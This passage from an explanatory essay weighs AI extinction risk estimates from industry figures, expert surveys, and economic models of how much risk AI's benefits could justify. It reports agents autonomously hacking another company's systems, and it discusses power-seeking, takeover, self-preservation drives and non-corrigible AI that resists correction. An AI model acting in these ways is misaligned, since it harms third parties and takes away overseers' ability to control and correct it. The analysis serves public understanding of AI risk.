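But LeCun's description doesn't really answer the worry. Forlini says that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face autonomously, so presumably nobody had asked for that attack. An agent trying to carry out its instructions can do harm by breaking into another company's computers, even without malice or a life of its own. This requires only a goal, the ability to work out how to reach it, and instructions that fail to rule out everything the agent's designers would object to. All three become more likely as companies give agents longer and more open-ended tasks.

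An owner can also lose control of a tool that they could in principle switch off. Achiam himself made this point in April 2023. Many people imagine AI taking power by force or stealth, he wrote, but "it won't have to take what it is given freely", because companies want AI to make complex decisions with little or no human oversight. A hospital or bank that can no longer run without its AI would have to stop operating to switch it off.

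The second claim is that progress will be gradual. In Seoul on October 12, LeCun argued that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and rule over humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Achiam, too, thinks that a very sudden leap is extremely unlikely and that physical limits largely rule it out. If both are right, each generation of models will be only a little more dangerous than the last. Dangerous behaviour should then show up first in systems too weak to do much damage, and engineers can fix it before they build stronger ones, which is roughly how aviation became safe.

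One reply is that AI may move quickly from expert level to surpassing the best humans. *My AI Opinions*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that in many fields AI went from worse than a child to expert level in a few years. It argues that the distance from an ordinary expert to someone above the top geniuses is smaller, so AI should cover it faster, as it did in chess and Go. The essay concedes that a shortage of computing power or the limits of current methods could slow progress at that point. LeCun's own concession may matter more. In Seoul he said that today's AI does little more than reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. Because AI is software, originality in software development could speed up AI's own development more directly than originality in any other field.

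Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, replies instead that even if there is time to correct mistakes, companies may not use it. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a lecture in Toronto in which Christiano said that the past three to six months had been extremely alarming and looked roughly as one would expect shortly before something really bad. He also thinks that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. So a sceptic and a pessimist could both expect warnings before a disaster but disagree about whether anyone will act on them.

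LeCun's comparison with jets depends on the same question. His estimate assumes proper safety standards, but he told Forlini that the sandboxes were "horribly designed" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Huang's reassurance also assumes that companies secure their products first. A risk that would be tiny if everyone followed good practice could be a good deal larger in the industry LeCun describes. He could reply that today's models are too weak for poor security to matter much, but the labs would then need to improve their security before the models become more capable.

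The third claim is that AI will not try to seize power. This contradicts instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being shut down, so capable systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resist control. In March 2023 Achiam argued against treating this as certain. For any goal of the form "make X true", there are countless more detailed goals such as "make X true by means of exactly these actions". A system with one of these detailed goals has no reason to acquire power unless the listed actions include it. If power-seeking goals are a vanishingly small part of all possible goals, a slightly misaligned system will almost certainly end up with a harmless one. Achiam did not claim to know that power-seeking goals are this rare, but he objected that people worried about extinction assume without proof that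 they are not.

However, developers do not pick goals at random from all possible goals. Customers pay for systems that can work out their own means, and the detailed goals leave no room for that. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* adds that most goals people might plausibly give an AI invite such subgoals, as most human ambitions do. In *The Problem*, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are confident enough of the danger to expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Achiam's argument is a good reply to that degree of confidence, but it is much weaker support for an estimate of one in a million. Someone who says "we don't know" whether AI will seek power needs other reasons for nearly all of their confidence that catastrophe is so unlikely.

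AI could take over only if all three claims were wrong. If each had a 10% chance of being wrong and the three were independent, the chance that all of them were wrong would be 0.1%. They probably aren't independent, because an AI much more capable than expected would be harder to control, would leave less time for corrections and would be better at getting power if it sought it. Suppose that if the first claim is wrong, each of the others has a 50% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is then 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%. A developer who would accept a risk of up to 1% would build the AI in the first case but not in the second, even though each claim considered separately has the same 10% chance of being wrong in both.

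Some catastrophes are not part of the calculation. Achiam gives the example of an obedient AI that helps people solve a scientific problem whose solution lets them build a weapon that kills everyone.

### What surveys of experts have found

LeCun, Huang and Achiam might be unusual. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning conferences several times since 2016. The 5% median mentioned earlier, for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, comes from its 2023 survey, which 2,778 authors answered. The median was 10% among another group of respondents, whose question specified human inability to control AI as the cause. That outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, and the wording alone may have doubled the answer. According to Field, roughly 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. These answers are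 now mainly of historical interest because they came well before the agents that alarmed Christiano.

Field's own survey, which appeared in 2025, is much smaller but gives more information about respondents' reasons. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. About two thirds were academics, 18 worked in industry and ten were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

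The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent. They expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

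| Average agreement, from 1 to 5 | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

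All three groups lean towards thinking that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and they are closer on this question than on any other. They disagree much more about whether people could switch it off anyway. In this sample, then, safety researchers and everyone else seem to disagree more about whether people can stop AI than about what drives it will develop.

Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the research. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents were also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the view that people overstate the risks,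 accounting for about 5% of the variation in that view. The influence could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. Participants read only one short text, so the result doesn't show that sceptics would resist stronger evidence.

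People's beliefs about whether AI can be controlled correlated with when they wanted it built. Field asked when the world should build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Those who answered "soon" rated the claim that we can always turn AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for those who answered "never". This is consistent with people wanting to build it because they think it is safe, but wanting to build it might also lead them to think so.

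### Do builders worry less than everyone else?

In Field's data, people in industry clearly worry less than safety researchers, and the two groups' average ratings are two full points apart on whether people overstate the risks. The samples are tiny. Apparently only seven of the ten safety researchers rated the statements, since each of their averages is a multiple of one-seventh, and the industry averages fit 14 people. A two-point gap is still too large to attribute to chance, but it is hardly surprising, because worry about catastrophe is a common reason for becoming a safety researcher.

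There is no such gap between industry and academia. People in industry scored 0.30 higher on the same statement, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Field's industry group includes any engineer or researcher who works on AI for a company, so it may have no one from a frontier developer.

Whether AI developers worry less than outsiders depends on which outsiders they are compared with. The Harvard audience mentioned earlier gave far higher estimates of the risk than AI researchers did, while in the 2022 forecasting tournament the professional-grade forecasters gave much lower estimates than the AI experts. Some of the firmest sceptics have never run an AI company of the kind that worries Christiano. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley and Inria, calls superintelligence a science-fiction term in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026). Gary Marcus,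 a longstanding critic of the industry, dismisses the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), though he thinks it is already doing harm and poses many real risks.

Jordan attributes the alarm inside the leading labs to naive young employees, many of whom trained in philosophy or the humanities and have never done disciplined engineering. That may be true of some, but it doesn't describe the people whose warnings have attracted the most attention. Christiano co-invented a technique that the whole industry uses, and Marcus notes that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the debate in September, had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

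There is little evidence that people who build AI think catastrophe is less likely than people in general do. Optimists may be more likely to go into AI development, but some frontier developers also attract people who join because they worry about the risk. The most prominent low estimates come from a chip seller, an investor and the founder of a company betting on a different kind of AI from today's language models, while several leaders of the largest developers give much higher estimates. Surveying staff at frontier developers and the public with the same questions would provide far better evidence than any collection of quotations.

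### Altman and Brockman

Even people who run the same company can disagree about the risk. On November 18, 2026, Sam Altman told the *New York Times* that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agree that it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI. He added that they differ over the risks and the steps needed to prevent a loss of control, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. He said they discuss these differences and try to reach a shared position.

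Altman and Brockman see much the same internal evidence, and both want people to stay in control. If they still judge the risks differently, the cause is probably a difference in belief. EconoTimes doesn't report which of them thinks the danger is greater, so its account can't be used to call either one the optimist or to put a number on the gap. Even with the same aim, they could accept different chances of losing control in return for the same benefits. An argument about safeguards may therefore be partly about how much delay the safeguards are worth.

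Altman also said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly consider handing control to AI, or even advocate it. His disagreement with them is deeper, because someone who wants AI to take over could accept all of his forecasts and still welcome the outcome he considers a catastrophe.

### What would confirm a belief gap

We can infer almost nothing about people's values from their low estimates of the risk. The ceiling on L / B was 4 for someone who builds at an estimated risk of 20%. It is 999,999 at Achiam's estimate of one in a million, and there is no ceiling at Huang's estimate of zero. Either of them could care about catastrophe as much as the most anxious member of the public, or hardly at all, and still build.

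To tell which, we need to know the estimate at which they would stop. Suppose LeCun said he would close AMI Labs if he came to believe its work carried a 1% chance of catastrophe. The public in the earlier example has the same threshold, so he would disagree with them only about belief. If he said 30%, they would also differ in values, and his low estimate would have hidden that difference. None of the statements by LeCun, Huang or Achiam described here includes such a number.

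## Developers who state substantial odds and keep building

A high estimate of catastrophic risk can show something about a person's values, as LeCun's and Huang's low estimates cannot, but only if we also know why the person continues the work. Several people who run or work for frontier developers, or help oversee one, have given high estimates.

| | Estimate | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
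| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5% to 50% | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | 2011 |
| Paul Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit | 20% | Most people dying within ten years of powerful AI | 2023 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 10% to 20% | Killer robots wiping out humanity | March 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | 2025 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade | September 2026 |

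No two of these estimates cover the same event over the same period. Hubinger's, for example, covers the decade beginning in September 2026, while Legg's covers the year after someone builds human-level AI.

### Musk and the stop button

Long before he founded xAI, Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon in 2014 and called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons in 2018, according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026). The same article dates his 10 to 20% estimate to March 2025. Three months later, he explained why he was building AI anyway. He said he had been dragging his feet until he realized that it was happening with or without him, and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes this and his remark that AI would most likely be good for humanity but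 that, if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

In July 2026 *The Economist* published an interview in which its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk whether he still believed the 10 to 20% figure. According to the summary accompanying one transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he did. But in the transcript itself, only Beddoes mentions the figure. Musk replies that the risk is "not zero", and when she asks again, he talks about the heat death of the universe. Il Foglio (2026) reports only that he did not retract his earlier fear.

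Beddoes then asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. Musk said yes, and in the headline of 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* he climbs aboard to enjoy the ride. But IT之家 reports that he added that if you can't do anything about it, you can only try to make the bad outcome as unlikely as possible. The English transcript attributes some of these words to Beddoes, but they lead straight into an account of founding OpenAI, which can only be Musk's. He seems to have been imagining a rocket that he was already on. If so, his answer doesn't show what odds he would accept if he could get off. In any case, someone who boards a rocket risks mainly their own life.

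Musk also said in *Elon Musk on AI* that he could see no way to stop AI, but that at times he thinks people "probably shouldn't press" a stop button even if they had one, since he considers enormous abundance for everyone the most likely result. The button would stop his rivals' AI too, so competition couldn't justify leaving it alone, and the justification has to come from the benefits. If Musk still puts the risk of extinction at 10% and would leave the button alone, he can count extinction as at most nine times as bad as success is good. At 20%, he can count it as at most four times as bad, whereas the public in the earlier example counted it as 99 times as bad.

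This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Musk hedged the remark with "at times", "perhaps" and "probably". If his estimate has fallen to 1% since March 2025, the ceiling rises to 99 and he might share the public's values exactly. His reason doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because abundance can be the most likely outcome whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 40%.

In the same interview, Musk said humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years, just as chimpanzees could hardly stay in charge of something so much cleverer than themselves. He also said it would be conceited to think he could control a superintelligence, and that people should instead make sure it has the right values and wants them to flourish. If the loss of control is permanent, it would be a catastrophe by this reference's definition, and Musk thinks it more likely than not, though he doesn't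 consider it a catastrophe. His 10 to 20% estimate covers only extinction. Someone could accept all his forecasts and still be horrified by the future he calls an age of abundance.

The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that Musk's optimism serves his own interests, since his companies are building both AI and robots.

### Legg, Hassabis and Altman

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked in 2011 how likely human extinction was within a year of something like human-level AI. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he replied. Someone willing to accept at most a 10% risk could not tell from that answer whether to build. The answer is closer to ignorance, Lohn's third category, than to a forecast. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes it but doesn't include any reason Legg gave for continuing to build.

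Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has declined to put a number on the risk. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a figure would suggest more precision than anyone has, but that the risk is certainly above zero and probably not negligible. He favours going ahead with cautious optimism, because AI might also cure diseases and end scarcity. In July 2026 he proposed that the US government set up a body through which the industry would test its own models for dangers.

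Sam Altman's statements are harder to convert into a probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* groups him with Musk and Amodei at 10 to 25%, but in his February 2015 blog post he only ranked superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity, which it could be even if the risk were small. In the same year he said that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, that means a probability above 50%. Someone who believed that and went on to found OpenAI for the sake of AI's benefits would have to think extinction less bad than success is good.

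*Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that Altman's quip shouldn't be taken literally, because someone who expected everyone they knew to die would show some grief or horror. The essay suggests that people in his position had heard the arguments, didn't want to look foolish by dismissing them, and never imagined the deaths as real. This is speculation about Altman's mind by people who oppose what he does, but it is at least as plausible as the literal reading.

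In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis, Legg and Amodei all signed a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but gave no probability. By September 2026 Altman was among the OpenAI leaders warning that AI was speeding into a scary and uncontrollable phase, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He has been concerned for eleven years, but he never says in these statements how large a risk would make him stop building.

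### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He worried most about recursive self-improvement, which he wrote would soon produce superhuman systems that could "acquire real power and resources" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026). He also wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private.

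*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes posts in which the researcher accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, but for different reasons. He writes that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". In his view, Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

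OpenAI's staff roughly resemble Developer A, which builds because it thinks the risk is tiny, and Anthropic's roughly resemble Developer B, which accepts a 20% risk for the sake of the gain. People who have not taken in the stakes may well give a low estimate, but they may also say 20% when asked and then go back to work as if they had said nothing. *Making Sense of the Death Race* argues that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually expect can all differ. The ceiling on L / B is meaningless for someone whose stated odds have no influence on their decision.

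The Anthropic staff in Coxon's account build because they think someone worse would do it otherwise, whereas Developer B builds for the gain. The staff could share the public's 1% threshold and still keep building, provided they believe that by staying they lower the total risk.

Coxon knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic, which he had joined only in July, according to a Daily Caller report cited by paddo (2026) in the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*. Yet his account of Anthropic is better supported, because people who still worked there backed it. His account of OpenAI fits less well with what some of its employees wrote that week. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, called for "extreme caution", and two members of the safety staff said that the labs should slow down. Coxon may have been describing OpenAI's other employees.

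Financial motives don't explain the resignation very well. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive with him 18 minutes before his first post, so he had briefed a reporter in advance. That helps to explain how quickly the posts spread, but doesn't affect whether they were true. His claim was also narrower than many readers assumed. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, not fake.

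Evan Hubinger wrote "Jacob is correct here", put the risk at over 10%, and said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to find a way to align superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that companies keep going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs ...".

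If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, and this holds at Anthropic, low estimates of the risk can't explain why the company keeps building AI, since the people with the most say over that decision are the most worried. But he gave no figures, and the pattern has more than one possible explanation. Senior staff may see the newest models first and be alarmed by them. Or the founders may have gone into AI because they were already worried, and later hired engineers who were not. In that case the pattern would reflect who joined when, more than what senior people learned on the job.

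On the day of Coxon's posts, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The next day Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment work, joined its nonprofit's board and safety committee. Axios reported that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happened. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

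Neither statement contains a number, but Christiano had published several estimates in April 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period at 46%. His p(doom) could accurately be reported as either 20% or 46%, depending on how doom is defined.

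Someone who thought such odds were far too high would have good reason to join the safety committee of a company that was going to build anyway, so his new position doesn't show that he finds the odds acceptable.

### Amodei's objection to the dice

In an interview well before 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%, and added that this left a 75 to 90% chance of everything going fine. His estimate covers more than extinction, since a civilization can survive a catastrophe.

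On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that he argued that if companies spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The next day he said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," a widely repeated remark that paddo traces to an interview with CNN.

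In the blog post, paddo also points out where Coxon and Amodei disagree. Coxon wrote that solving the problem might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities, whereas Amodei, in his essay, ruled out halting training or technical progress. paddo concludes that the two men never disagreed about the danger, only about who should be in charge, but that doesn't follow. They could agree about how dangerous the present course is and still disagree about how much safer a careful company can make it, which is a difference in belief.

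In his second essay, published in November, Amodei objects to the idea of "grim cosmic dice", as described earlier, because he thinks the chance of disaster depends on how developers build AI. For example, whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and on how well the developer tests them. He says the risk of losing control also depends on how well researchers can see what is going on inside a model. He accepts that no choices can bring the risk to zero but thinks the right ones can make it "very small".

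The same person can consistently describe the risk as very small and as 25% if the first estimate assumes good choices and the second allows for the choices people will probably make. Suppose there is a 60% chance that companies and governments will act wisely, and that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if they do and 60% if they don't. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 60%, or about 25%. Most of that comes from the possibility of bad choices, so the head of a company could reasonably say that what matters is how people build AI.

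But developers still have to decide whether to build at all. Suppose a developer has a fast plan with a 20% risk of catastrophe and a careful plan with a 5% risk, leaving aside for now the drawbacks of the extra care.

| | L (with B = 1) | Acceptance threshold | Value of the fast plan (20%) | Value of the careful plan (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 99 | 1% | −19 | −4 |
| A company that counts the loss as nine times the gain | 9 | 10% | −1 | +0.5 |
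| Developer B | 3 | 25% | +0.2 | +0.8 |

All three prefer the careful plan, even though they have very different values. Developer B, the least cautious of them, would give up as much as 0.6, more than half of what it hopes to gain from success, to switch from the fast plan to the careful one. So Amodei is right that "how" is a real question, and that people who disagree about much else can often agree on it. For the company in the middle row, the choice of plan also determines whether it builds. But the public still opposes building under either plan, and Developer B would build under both.

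The dice argument therefore changes the question from whether the present risk is acceptable to whether the risk that remains after the best available precautions is acceptable. The disagreement would disappear only if precautions could push that remaining risk below everyone's threshold, which for the public in this example is 1%. Amodei may mean something that low by "very small", but he doesn't give a figure.

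Amodei writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is more than most of his rivals have offered. If Anthropic would stop in that case, then the fact that others would keep building cannot be a sufficient reason for Anthropic to continue.

The condition is of little use as an acceptance threshold, however. A company that thought it had a 30% chance of building superintelligence safely would not have to stop, because it would still believe that safe building was possible. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence doesn't trigger the condition either, since researchers might find one. Outsiders would learn far more about a company's values from a commitment to stop if the estimated risk under its actual plan rose above, say, 5%, even if they distrusted the estimate.

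### The reasons they give

Developers who state high odds of catastrophe defend their decision to continue with three main arguments. The first is that AI will bring benefits, which make B larger in the terms used here. The second is that nobody can stop AI, which would put one developer's added risk close to zero. The third is that a careful developer can displace careless ones or improve their behaviour, which would make its added risk negative.

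Musk sees abundance as the benefit of AI, while Amodei looks mainly to medicine, for personal reasons. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years (Fortune, 2025). Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more than anything else to speed up the search for treatments. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 podcast, John Collison asked him whether the greatest AI risk might be regulating too much and missing the gains. Amodei answered that he understood those stakes because members of his family had died of diseases that doctors could cure a few years later.

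Musk also gives the least qualified version of the argument that AI is inevitable. He told Beddoes that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to, and that one can either be sad about it or "join the club". Amodei's version is more limited. In June 2026 he told Good Morning America that a pause would work only if every relevant developer, including those in hostile countries, agreed to it and everyone could verify it, but he thought the world should at least be willing to try. Marks's "commercial pressure" is a little different, since a company can yield to it without believing that its rivals would do any worse.

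Anthropic was founded on the third reason, that a careful builder makes everyone safer. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". A company shows that a safety practice is workable and publishes the method, and competitors copy it because they want the same employees and customers. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

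Amodei explicitly denies that the Race to the Top means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI, which is close to what Coxon says Anthropic's staff are doing. Both may be describing the company accurately. Amodei says the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company following it would therefore try to stay ahead, which could look to an employee very much like a race to build AI first.

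OpenAI began with a similar idea. Musk told Beddoes that he helped create it as a counterweight to Google, which then had more or less a monopoly on AI. Anthropic later split off from OpenAI and, in his view, now leads the field. He conceded that these steps had sped up AI, which "wasn't really my intention".

Both companies' case for careful building now also includes the hope that more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. Nolan attributes the most recent statement of this idea to Pachocki, who nevertheless considers a race towards recursive self-improvement risky and favours binding rules to slow it.

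Some statements don't fit neatly into one of these categories. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens, even if it turns out badly, fits none of them because it is not a claim about benefit to humanity or about what rivals will do. Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first fits two, because he assumes both that those states will build AI and that the result would be worse if they built it first.

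The reasons also weaken one another. If AI is coming whatever any one company does, so are its cures, and a developer that relies on inevitability can claim only to bring them sooner or to make them more likely to arrive without a disaster. Amodei avoids this problem by treating AI's arrival as more or less fixed but how it arrives as open. In November he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". An agreement that bound every country and could be verified by inspectors would make a pause feasible and address his worry about authoritarian states. His case against a pause would then depend on the benefits of AI and on his belief that companies can build it safely.

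## How much risk the benefits could justify

Some people state their acceptance threshold. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Why am I not terrified of AI?* in March 2023. In the post, he says he would accept perhaps a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He calls this probability his "Faust parameter". In the two-outcome model, a 2% threshold means counting the catastrophe as 49 times as bad as the answers would be good.

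He had introduced the idea less than two weeks earlier in *Should GPT exist?*, and some readers mistook the 2% for his estimate of the risk. When someone asked for an estimate, he again gave roughly 2%, this time for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. Someone whose estimate equals their threshold should be indifferent, but he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution", probably because he thought the race was about as likely, or more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity. He already believed humanity faced a risk well above 2% this century from war, climate change and other dangers. If AI is as likely to prevent extinction as to cause it, it adds nothing to the total risk, and he could get the answers he wanted without increasing that risk.

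It also matters whether a risk threshold applies to each model separately or to all of them together. Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for each rival's models too. The chance of surviving 35 such releases is 0.98³⁵, or 49%. A company that judges only its next model could therefore stay within its limit every time and still be more likely than not to end in disaster.

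### Growth against extinction

Aaronson's 2% is a gut feeling. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, tries to derive a threshold from what people seem to want in the rest of their lives. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, supposes that running an advanced AI makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. After T years, each person consumes c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to maximize

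e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero. Running the AI slightly longer gains g × u′(c)c in extra wellbeing and loses δ × u(c) in expected deaths. Society should therefore continue as long as

δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about safety suggest that they value a year of life at about $250,000, and they consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. Jones made up both rates for illustration.

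How long that takes depends on how quickly life becomes more precious as people get richer. Jones uses a standard formula,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

in which γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2, it becomes ū − 1/c, which can never exceed ū. If we set today's consumption at 1, then v = 6 implies ū = 7. An average American already has 6 of the 7 units of wellbeing that money could ever provide.

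| γ | How much richer people get before stopping | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

At a yearly risk δ of 2%, society should never start, for any γ in the table, because δ × v is already 12% and g is only 10%. Of two people with γ = 1, one who puts the yearly risk at 1% would run the AI for forty years, and one who puts it at 2% would not run it at all.

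In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once, and success could bring infinite consumption. With γ = 2, the gain is 1 unit of wellbeing and the loss is 6, so the formula from the two-outcome model gives a threshold of 1 / (1 + 6), or 14%. Jones's threshold is half that, 7.1%, because people would get 2% richer each year without AI, so AI would add less to their wellbeing. With γ = 3, his threshold is 2.6%. With γ at 1 or below, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

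### Why longer lives change the answer

The thresholds change greatly if AI also improves medicine, for example by cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
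| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year and loses another 1% a year to ordinary deaths, so an unchanging future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of present wellbeing. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the future is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. The planner would accept up to a 25% risk of losing everything for that gain, even if nobody got any richer. Extra years of life don't have the diminishing returns that make extra money nearly worthless to someone already rich.

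If γ is 2 or 3, the amount of risk worth accepting therefore depends heavily on whether AI would cure people's diseases and hardly at all on whether it would make them rich or infinitely rich. Amodei's hopes for medicine are a much better reason to accept risk than Musk's hopes for abundance. They are also easier to test, at least in part, because less powerful AI might deliver some of the cures without the danger. Any cure it delivers would leave less for superintelligence to add.

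### A planner who accepts almost nothing

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, asks a similar question and reaches far lower limits. Its benevolent planner chooses between growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and, in the main case, growth of 30% a year with one. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year and has a risk aversion of 1.5, on the same scale as Jones's γ. On these assumptions, the planner accepts a risk of immediate extinction only if it is below 0.28%.

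An AI could also cause extinction later. It might start with good goals but be non-corrigible, meaning it would resist changes to those goals when people learned they were mistaken. The paper assumes that the risk of immediate extinction is 0.003% and that a non-corrigible AI would kill everyone after 50 years. The planner then tolerates at most a 1.2% chance that the AI is non-corrigible. This limit is about four times the one for immediate extinction because, at a 3% discount rate, everything after the fiftieth year counts for only 22% of its full value. If extinction were certain, the planner would build the AI only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover.

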